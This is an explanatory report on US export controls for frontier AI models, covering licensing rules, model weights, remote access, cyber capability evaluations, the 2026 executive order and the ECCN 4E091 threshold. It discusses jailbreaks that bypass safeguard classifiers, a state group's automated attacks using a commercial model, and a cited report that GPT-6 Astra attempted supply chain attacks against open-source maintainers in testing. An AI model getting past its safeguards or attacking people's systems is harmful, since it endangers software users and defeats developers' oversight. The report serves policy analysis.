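# Export controls on frontier AI models and their capabilities

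## Export control rules and the parts of an AI model

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory and who may receive them. They developed around physical goods such as machine tools, aircraft parts and, later, computer chips. In the 2020s the United States extended them to the chips used to train artificial intelligence, and then began to apply them to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. These models can write software, find security flaws and answer expert questions in chemistry and biology, and governments have started to treat such abilities as strategic goods.

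Unlike physical goods, an AI model can be used abroad without being shipped. A customer in Jakarta can type a question to a model in an Oregon data centre and read the reply. The customer gains the use of the model's abilities, but only the text of the reply leaves the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the question of what the company has transferred, and to whom, as unsettled in American law. The question became pressing in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Any answer has to start from definitions that officials wrote with hardware, blueprints and conventional software in mind.

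### Munitions rules and dual-use rules

Most US export controls fall under two sets of rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons, military equipment and related services on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Other agencies handle some narrower subjects. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers nuclear reactor equipment, and the Treasury covers financial sanctions.

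Items covered by the EAR are usually called "dual-use". BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to the regulations, defines a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as applications in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The EAR also cover purely civilian goods and some military items that do not warrant control under the ITAR. A commercial language model, which a bank and a weapons laboratory can both use, falls by default under the EAR rather than the ITAR.

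BIS says the controls are meant to slow the spread of weapons of mass destruction, to limit the military strength of certain countries and their capacity to support terrorism, and occasionally to conserve goods in short supply at home. It also acknowledges that many controls work better when other countries adopt the same ones. That is the reason for bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods.

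### How a machine tool gets a licence

Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio receives a foreign order for a precision milling machine that cuts turbine blades for power stations but could cut missile parts equally well. BIS's *Part 732*, a guide to the licensing steps, reduces the manufacturer's task to five questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will use it for, and what else they do.

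Jurisdiction comes first. Nearly everything located in the United States is "subject to the EAR", which means only that BIS has authority over the item. Most exports do not need a licence.

The Commerce Control List has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each divided into five groups, lettered A to E, according to BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the regulations. A machine tool belongs to category 2, materials processing, and group B, test, inspection and production equipment, so its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) will begin with 2B. Entries on the list depend on technical parameters that an engineer can measure, such as accuracy, which BIS defines as the maximum deviation from an accepted standard or true value. Another definition describes a machine tool after its maker has done everything feasible to remove systematic positioning errors. Anyone who wants to list an AI model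 needs a comparable number, but a model's abilities are harder to measure than the travel of a spindle.

The manufacturer is responsible for classifying the machine correctly, though it can ask BIS for a ruling. An item that matches no entry falls into a residual class called EAR99. If the machine has an ECCN, the entry lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security. The manufacturer then checks the Country Chart, a grid with destinations down one side and reasons for control across the top. An X in the relevant cell means that the machine needs a licence for that country. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria are outside the chart and have their own rules.

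Even if the cell is blank, the manufacturer must check the buyer and every other party against the government's lists. These include a list of people who have lost their export privileges and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive specified items only under a licence. The manufacturer must also consider the end use, meaning what the customer will use the machine for. End-use controls generally apply even to EAR99 goods. For example, a simple lathe that could otherwise go almost anywhere without a licence needs one if the seller knows that it is going to a prohibited weapons programme.

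BIS lets exporters rely on what customers tell them until a "red flag" appears. Its examples, which suit a product like the milling machine, include a customer who declines installation and testing covered by the price, or who orders equipment wired for 120 volts in a country that runs on 220. The exporter must then inquire, and it may not avoid this duty by telling its sales staff to steer conversations away from the end use.

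If the machine needs a licence, the manufacturer first looks for a licence exception, a standing permission for certain items, destinations and users. If no exception fits, it applies to BIS for a licence. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments vote on the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides matters before it by majority. BIS can approve the application, attach conditions or refuse it, and the applicant can appeal a refusal. The manufacturer keeps its records for five years.

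### Exports without a shipment

Shipping a machine from Ohio to a buyer in a foreign country is an export. If the buyer later sends it to another foreign country, that is a reexport, and American rules still apply. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, as when the buyer sells the machine to a local missile plant. All three can require a licence.

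DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production, use or repair of an item, whether on paper, in a file or spoken aloud. It gives "models" as one form this information can take. The overlap with the term "AI model" is a coincidence, since lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), trace the word in the regulation back to at least 1996. BIS does not put all technology on its list. Under a rule that appears in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, listed controls attach to technology "required" for the development, production or use of listed items, such as drawings for a listed milling machine.

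If the Ohio manufacturer shows those drawings to a foreign engineer who works in its own plant, the disclosure is a deemed export under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations. BIS treats it as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR are stricter and, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, treat a disclosure as an export to every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency.

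A "release" triggers a deemed export. It can be either an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of the same material. The definition dates from a rule that BIS (2016) issued to overhaul its basic terms. An inspection counts only if it reveals the material. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained at the time that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology that nobody has disclosed.

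Some of the rules on encryption follow the same logic. A company is not exporting unclassified technology or software when it sends or stores it abroad, provided it encrypts the material end to end, to a federal standard or an equally effective one, and does not intentionally store it in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia. The export occurs when someone decrypts the material. BIS therefore also controls "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys, if the person who provides it knows that an unauthorised release will result. Licence keys for commercial software are subject to the same licence requirements as the software they unlock. If a customer is added to the Entity List after buying a program, and BIS now requires a licence for that program, the next key needs a licence too.

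BIS can also control goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The item must also meet the rule's conditions on destination or user. The standard example is a chip made in Asia with American equipment. Separately, a foreign product generally comes under the EAR when controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations. For some sensitive items, any amount of that content is enough.

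### Quick controls and published information

Writing a new list entry takes time. While officials decide how to classify an item, they can put it in a temporary category, the 0Y521 series. Lawyers at Mayer Brown suggest in a Mondaq article that BIS could use this series for AI models once the agency has settled on technical parameters.

BIS can act even faster by sending an is-informed letter, which notifies one company, without prior public rulemaking, that it now needs a licence for the exports BIS names. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly often about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and public rules often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The June 2026 order to Anthropic took this form. The drawback is that the government does not publish the letters, so other firms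 have to guess which exports need a licence.

The EAR also have a large exclusion for "published" technology and software, which matters a great deal for AI. Technology and software count as published once they are available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, whether on an open website or through a paid subscription that anyone may buy. Fundamental research intended for publication is also excluded, but if a company decides to keep its results proprietary, they come back under BIS's authority. BIS has made narrow exceptions for some digital files that it treats as too dangerous for the general rule. Certain encryption software stays under control after publication, as do computer files ready to drive a machine that makes firearms.

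### What there is to control in a frontier model

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, the model's architecture and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are also the part most like an ordinary export, because they are a file that can be copied. In January 2025 BIS created a separate entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models, and it rescinded that entry in November 2026. Unpublished weights without an entry are most naturally classified as EAR99. BIS still has authority over them, but an exporter needs a licence only if the destination is embargoed, the recipient is barred, the use is prohibited, or BIS has imposed a requirement by letter.

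Export rules treat source code, which programmers write, differently from object code, which computers execute and few people can read. Sending either one out of the country is an export. Showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague in California is a deemed export, but giving that colleague object code is not. Developers have published a good deal of the software used to train AI models, and published code is outside the EAR.

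Training know-how is harder to classify. It includes how to select data, how to keep a long training run from failing, and which promising ideas did not work. Much of it is in employees' heads and crosses borders when they change jobs. Because the rule ties controls on know-how to listed items and trained models are not listed, general knowledge of how to train one has no obvious item to fall under, although knowledge about making advanced chips does. Under a separate power that covers people instead of information, Americans anywhere need permission to support weapons of mass destruction programmes or certain foreign military-intelligence users, even if no American item is involved.

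Most customers use a model only by sending prompts through a website or a programming interface. The developer's computers send back answers, and the weights stay on those computers. According to Mondaq, BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, but the June 2026 letter was based on the opposite assumption.

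Unlike the weights, a model's answers reach the user. A single answer could be controlled technology if, for example, it contained unpublished information required to build a listed machine tool. Harvard Law Review credits the law professor Alan Rozenshtein with raising this theory. Under it, the legal status of a conversation would depend on the content of each reply, and a provider would struggle to know in advance which replies need a licence. Even if every individual answer is harmless, a rival can collect a very large number of them and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

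All of this depends on computing power. Chips are physical goods with ECCNs, and BIS can treat them much as it treats the milling machine. But a foreign company can also rent chips in somebody else's data centre, and according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. A November 2026 rule addresses this with an end-use control on the chips. Suppliers need a licence if they know that the chips are bound for a data centre that will provide computing power above a set threshold to companies based in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The control can also apply to chips already in place. An operator that later decides to provide such access must first get authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

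| Part | Route across a border | Kind of control that could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Copying the file to a machine abroad; theft; giving a foreign employee access to the file | List entry with licences by destination; end-use and end-user controls; is-informed letter; foreign direct product rule for weights trained abroad on American chips |
| Open weights | Public download | A restriction before release, or a new exception to the exclusion for published material |
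| Code | Electronic transfer; showing source code to a foreign engineer | List entry; deemed-export licence for source code |
| Training know-how | Documents, conversations, visits, hiring | Deemed-export licence where the knowledge is required for a listed item; limits on what Americans may support |
| Running service | Use from abroad, or by a foreign national inside the United States | Is-informed letter (on disputed authority); a new statute on remote access; customer screening |
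| Single answers | Text, code or designs sent to the user | Technology controls on unpublished information required for a listed item |
| Answers in bulk | Mass querying, then training another model on the replies | Licence requirement on the service; end-user controls; account checks and usage limits |
| Chips | Freight, sometimes through a third country | List entry and Country Chart; Entity List; foreign direct product rule |
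| Rented computing power | Remote use of a data centre | End-use control on the chips inside it; customer checks by the operator |

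## How developers and security agencies assess the same capability

To decide whether a model needs an export licence, officials need an estimate of how much it would help a foreign attacker. Much of that information is in the technical specification for a machine tool, but a developer and a security agency can reach opposite conclusions from the same test results for a model because they use different baselines. The clearest example is the ability to find software flaws, which the American government concentrated on in 2026.

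### A product and a weapon

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as reading a password file. If the makers do not yet know about it, security researchers call it a zero-day, because the makers have had no days to fix it. Whoever finds a vulnerability can report it so that the makers can issue a patch. The finder can also write an exploit, which is code that uses the vulnerability to break in. The search is mostly the same for both purposes.

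According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers by April 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. A developer sees this capability as a product advance, since any company that writes or runs software has a reason to pay for it. A security agency also sees faster weapons development, because hostile intelligence services need exploits and until recently depended on a small number of skilled people to produce them.

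Developers and security agencies both recognize that the same capability can be used for attack and defense. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the abilities of Mythos 5, a later model, make it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors", while the government wants to use such models to protect its own networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) faces a further complication because it defends American government systems but also collects intelligence from foreign ones, and it can no longer use a software flaw once the company responsible patches it.

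### Where the two methods differ

Developers and security agencies both try to estimate uplift, meaning how much more a user can do with the model than with the tools already available. The estimate depends first on which tools count as available. A developer normally compares the model with the best public tool. For example, under a scale Anthropic has proposed for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), a jailbreak scores low for capability gain if weaker models or other common tools can do the same thing. An agency compares the model with what a particular adversary has now. That adversary may lack the staff to use the best public tool, or it may own private tools that are better than anything on the market.

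Publicly available capabilities also improve over time. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and it later measured smaller gaps. It warned that these results did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A developer can reasonably argue that a six-month advantage will soon be worthless, but that argument is less reassuring to an agency trying to protect hospitals during those six months.

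Developers and security agencies also picture different users. A developer's typical customer is a programmer fixing a bug, and safeguards that block legitimate requests make the model less useful to customers. An agency thinks about the most capable hostile user, who has the time, money and custom software to direct the model through a long attack. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, cites a case that Anthropic itself reported. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets, using its own software to direct a commercially available model. Testing how ordinary customers use a model would not have predicted this.

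Safeguards may also fail. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. As a safety margin, it sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless too. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin, a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic reported that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, but it also thought that making any model fully robust was probably impossible.

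Anthropic's draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has four criteria: capability gain, the number of different offensive tasks for which the technique works, the effort needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily somebody else could obtain it. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak reports to deal with first. It is less useful for estimating the chance of a serious jailbreak that nobody has reported yet, which is what worries an agency. The main question in the June dispute over Fable 5's safeguards was how serious one reported bypass was. Safeguards also offer no protection once someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers.

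Each time a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw, a developer can count it as a gain for defenders. But a patch helps only those who install it, and a small utility may take months to install it. A security agency may therefore give the same repair less credit, particularly if the systems it worries about most are old and rarely updated.

Much of a developer's evidence is public, so other researchers can repeat a comparison with a weaker model and argue about the result. An agency may know from intelligence what a foreign service can already do, but it cannot publish that without revealing how it found out. The developer is then arguing against an assessment it cannot read. The agency is at a disadvantage if it sees a model only shortly before release, because the developer may have spent months learning what the model can do.

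### The same numbers, different answers

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that a group of attackers finds 10 usable flaws a month with public tools. With a narrow bypass of a new model's safeguards it would find 12, and with the unrestricted model it would find 60. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the safeguards fail completely, and that otherwise the attackers have only the narrow bypass. Their gain over public tools is 50 flaws if the safeguards fail and 2 if they hold. The expected gain is

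0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 50 = 1.9 + 2.5 = 4.4 flaws a month.

Complete failure has a one in twenty chance of happening but accounts for more than half of the expected gain. If *p* is the chance of complete failure, the expected gain is 2 + 48*p* flaws a month, so each extra percentage point adds about half a flaw a month. When *p* is above roughly 4%, complete failure contributes more to the expected gain than the narrow bypass does.

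The expected gain also depends on how many flaws the adversary can already find. An adversary with few experts and poor tools might find only 4 a month today. The narrow bypass would add 8 and the unrestricted model 56, so the expected gain at a 5% failure chance is 10.4 flaws a month. A well-equipped intelligence service might already find 14 a month with private tools. It would ignore the narrow bypass, which is worse than its own tools, and would gain only if the safeguards failed completely, so its expected gain is 0.05 × 46 = 2.3.

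| Flaws the attackers find today | Expected monthly gain, 1% failure chance | 5% failure chance | 20% failure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (few experts, poor tools) | 8.5 | 10.4 | 17.6 |
| 10 (best public tools) | 2.5 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| 14 (good private tools) | 0.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 |

Using the same measurements of the model, a developer that compares it with public tools and trusts its safeguards would estimate a gain of 2.5 flaws. An agency that worries about poorly equipped adversaries and doubts the safeguards would estimate 17.6, about seven times as many.

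The choice of adversary matters most when the safeguards are good. At a 1% failure chance, the poorly equipped adversary gains about 18 times as much as the well-equipped one, but at 20% it gains only about twice as much. Looking at the real adversary can also make a model seem less dangerous. If the main worry is a service with excellent private tools, the agency's baseline gives a lower figure than the developer's.

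Defenders' use of the model can turn attackers' net gain into a loss. Suppose defenders use it to repair 3 flaws a month that attackers would otherwise have used. Against the public baseline, attackers' net gain falls from 4.4 to 1.4 flaws at a 5% failure chance. At 1%, it is about −0.5, so the release leaves attackers slightly worse off. The break-even point is a failure chance of about 2%. Nobody can currently measure the reliability of safeguards against a determined state to within a percentage point or two, so a developer and an agency could both assess the release honestly and still disagree about whether it helps attackers.

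Averages can also mislead, because every group of attackers can use a published universal jailbreak at once. A developer deciding whether a release is good on balance can reasonably use the average of 4.4, but an official responsible for the power grid has to plan for a month in which the number is 50.

### What the cyber tests measure

Only some of the numbers in such a calculation come from real tests, and AISI has published some of the most informative. It tests models on 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, in areas including reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), cryptography and the exploitation of websites. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*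 reports a later comparison in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by about four points, so a gap that small between models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

AISI built cyber ranges because a real attack requires many skills in sequence, while a narrow task tests only one. These ranges are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all ten.

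AISI then tested a later version of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, although Digital Watch earlier reported 2 of 10.

By a standard statistical calculation, 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved, because every earlier attempt by any model had failed.

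AISI acknowledges that the ranges have no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and that the model starts with access to the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as limiting its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" where an attacker has already gained access.

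A developer can fairly use these limits to argue that the results exaggerate the danger to a well-run bank. An agency can answer that an attacker may try again. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is about 83%. But repeated attempts are possible only if nobody notices the failures, and the ranges can't show whether anyone would, because they had no alarms. The ranges also test the model alone, so they don't measure uplift, which is how much a model helps a person. The average of 22 steps could therefore understate the danger, because a skilled human could take over where the model gets stuck.

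### Levels that developers set for themselves

Developers turn such results into decisions by defining capability thresholds in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

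OpenAI first treated a launch as High in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. Irregular, a security laboratory that worked with OpenAI on testing the model, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 34 (15%).

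The evidence on well-protected targets is mixed. Socket, a security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's own experts found Astra could exploit a hardened kernel, the protected core of an operating system, within 12 hours. The exploit gave an ordinary user of the machine greater privileges. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its tests, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's results alone would not establish that Astra meets the 2025 definition of Critical. Given the consequences of being wrong, it still seems reasonable for a developer to apply the higher level when its own experts have found a working exploit.

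Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend more explicitly on the user. CB-1 covers models that would significantly help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could cause far greater harm. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. A model can speed up an expert team's work without enabling a new class of weapon, so the two findings are consistent. An agency concerned about a state laboratory working on a known chemical or biological agent might care more about that uplift than about whether the model crossed CB-2.

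Each of these levels triggers the developer's own precautions but does not make an export licence necessary. A company can change its definitions of the levels without asking the government.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the government its own threshold. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The order set a 60-day deadline for this work.

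Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The government and the developer can then choose together which partners get the model early, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware, a draft that Trump declined to sign in May had a 90-day window, and an early draft would have made the review mandatory.

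The order also addresses defenders' gains by creating a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. In terms of the invented example, the clearinghouse is meant to raise the number of flaws that defenders repair, and the review lets the government see the 60.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the order as a source of licensing power, but they keep the powers they already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to stop foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI concludes that the government can also require what it has asked companies to offer voluntarily.

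The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the order's logic to the treatment of sensors and lasers under the Wassenaar Arrangement, because the order treats advanced models as possible dual-use tools that the government should see early. The comparison is apt, but the order does not define a covered frontier model, whereas an exporter can look up the performance level at which a laser is controlled. The report also notes that the review will miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if 30 days is too short.

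The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could cross a developer's biological threshold without becoming a covered model. The order also does not explicitly provide for repeating the pre-release review, which tests one version of a model. AISI's results with the newer version of Mythos Preview show that a model can improve considerably without a new name or launch.

### A threshold that outsiders cannot see

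The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A day earlier, advocacy groups had asked the President to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes a case for keeping the review secret. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the review's practical purpose is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train a model for the test and for adversaries to learn which attacks worry the NSA most.

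These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but weaker ones to keep the thresholds secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) notes that export-control rules have for decades used published, unclassified thresholds, such as encryption key length or hardware performance. Companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by classified tests. RUSI points to another approach in the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to request documents and evaluate general-purpose models.

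A useful public threshold would be difficult to write. Computing power is easy to count but is a poor guide to how well a model finds flaws, and a score on a public benchmark becomes less informative once developers train for it. Even so, De Mooy's proposal seems better than leaving developers to guess. With a rough public screen, a company would at least know when to expect a review, and officials could still use their classified tests to make the decision. Favouritism would also be easier to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that government involvement in choosing early users could be weaponised against companies in conflict with the administration. The government had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a separate dispute with the Pentagon.

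### The White House accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirement.

Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company corrects any problems. The accord covers biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, so it is broader than the June benchmark. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not break into technical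 systems in unintended ways.

Of the accord's additions, the external auditor matters most to the dispute between developers and agencies, because it could give both sides better evidence about how often safeguards fail. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. The companies will instead meet to establish standards. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, so a company could pass the audit while using a baseline that the NSA would reject.

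The accord suggests that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. On the same day, Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days and to use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Neither document sets a limit on how much uplift a developer's model may give a foreign customer.

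## Controls on model weights

Of the ways a frontier model can reach another country, copying its weights is the easiest to fit into export law. Like a shipment of machine parts, a transfer of the file has a sender, a recipient and a time. The file can also fit on a portable drive. A model with 500 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) takes up about one terabyte if each number occupies two bytes.

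Someone who copies a drive containing a model's weights has almost the whole capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the first rule to put weights on the control list. The bureau chose weights because outsiders can often find a model's architecture and supporting code in public documents, or work them out, but the code produces meaningless output without trained weights. Training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more.

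A developer can close a customer's account, but it can't recall a copy of the weights. Anyone who has a copy needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it. About 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold a one-terabyte file of weights.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS placed its new entry, ECCN 4E091, in category 4 (computers) and group E (technology), treating weights as technology rather than software. The entry covered the weights of a closed model if the developer had used at least 10^26 computational operations to train it. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. According to a legal summary on Mondaq (2025), BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria when it issued the rule, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

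Open-weight models were exempt however much computing power was used to train them. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold, and it judged that for the time being the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a bank in Warsaw could therefore have published the same weights online without one.

A company could also take an open model, train it further and keep the result private without coming under the entry, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. In the preamble, BIS set that limit at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the number needed to train a model as capable as the best open one, whichever was higher. The summary on Mondaq gives lower figures, 10^25 operations and 10%, so a company that added 1.5 × 10^25 operations would have been within the preamble's limit but possibly over the one in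 the summary.

BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open model, because an adversary would have no reason to steal a file when it could download a better one. The working threshold was therefore

max(10^26, *C*),

where *C* is the number of operations needed to train a model that matches the best open one across a set of widely used benchmarks. A developer could make this comparison itself or ask BIS for a ruling. The AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) and the Energy Department were to provide technical opinions.

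### Who could receive the weights

Exporting covered weights to any destination required a licence, but BIS made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These companies could receive covered weights anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, provided they stored them in a facility that met specified security standards. Other companies faced a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would refuse the licence unless the applicant gave it a good reason not to.

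The exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was located, according to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A Japanese company could store American weights in its own data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company with a laboratory in Tokyo could not use the exception. Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore were not on the list, although Poland is a NATO ally.

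| Transfer of weights | Treatment under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Closed model, 9 × 10^25 operations, to a company in Brazil | No licence under 4E091 |
| Closed model, 1.2 × 10^26 operations, to a Japanese company's data centre in Japan or Brazil | No licence if the facility met the security conditions |
| The same model, to a Brazilian company's laboratory in Japan | Licence required, presumption of denial |
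| The same model, to a company in China | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| The same model, published for anyone to download | No licence |
| Closed model of the same size, trained in Abu Dhabi on US-controlled chips, to a company in India | Licence required, presumption of denial |

Companies based in the favoured places did not need a deemed-export licence for their permanent foreign employees to work with covered weights. An American developer, for example, could let Indian engineers on its permanent staff work on its own model.

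BIS also wrote that the rule imposed no new restrictions on using models remotely through applications or programming interfaces. It wanted foreign customers to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. The control therefore mainly affected developers and cloud companies that wanted to store weights abroad, for example to serve customers there better.

### Weights trained abroad

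Developers could have avoided a rule limited to American weights by training their models overseas. BIS closed this gap with a new foreign direct product rule, which treated a data centre as a kind of factory. If a developer abroad used advanced chips or servers subject to the EAR to produce weights that met the 4E091 criteria, the weights were subject to the EAR too. This remained true even if the developer moved the model to other chips for a final round of training.

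In the last row of the table, the developer in Abu Dhabi would have needed US government permission to send its own model to India, even if no American had worked on it. BIS justified this by noting that many foreign developers used chips made directly with American technology. The rule was weaker against a developer that trained only on chips outside American jurisdiction. It formally covered a Chinese company that had obtained American chips, but BIS would have had few ways to make that company apply for a licence.

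BIS also warned US cloud companies about customers that might export model weights. If a cloud company trains a covered model for the American subsidiary of a Singapore-based company, it hands over the weights inside the United States, but the subsidiary could send them to its parent within hours. BIS listed this arrangement as a red flag, and a cloud company that did not ask about the customer's export plans risked helping with a violation.

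### Working out the threshold

Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word in the training text. About two of the six go into the model's prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weights. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do, only those enter the calculation. Therefore

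operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model that uses 500 billion parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26.

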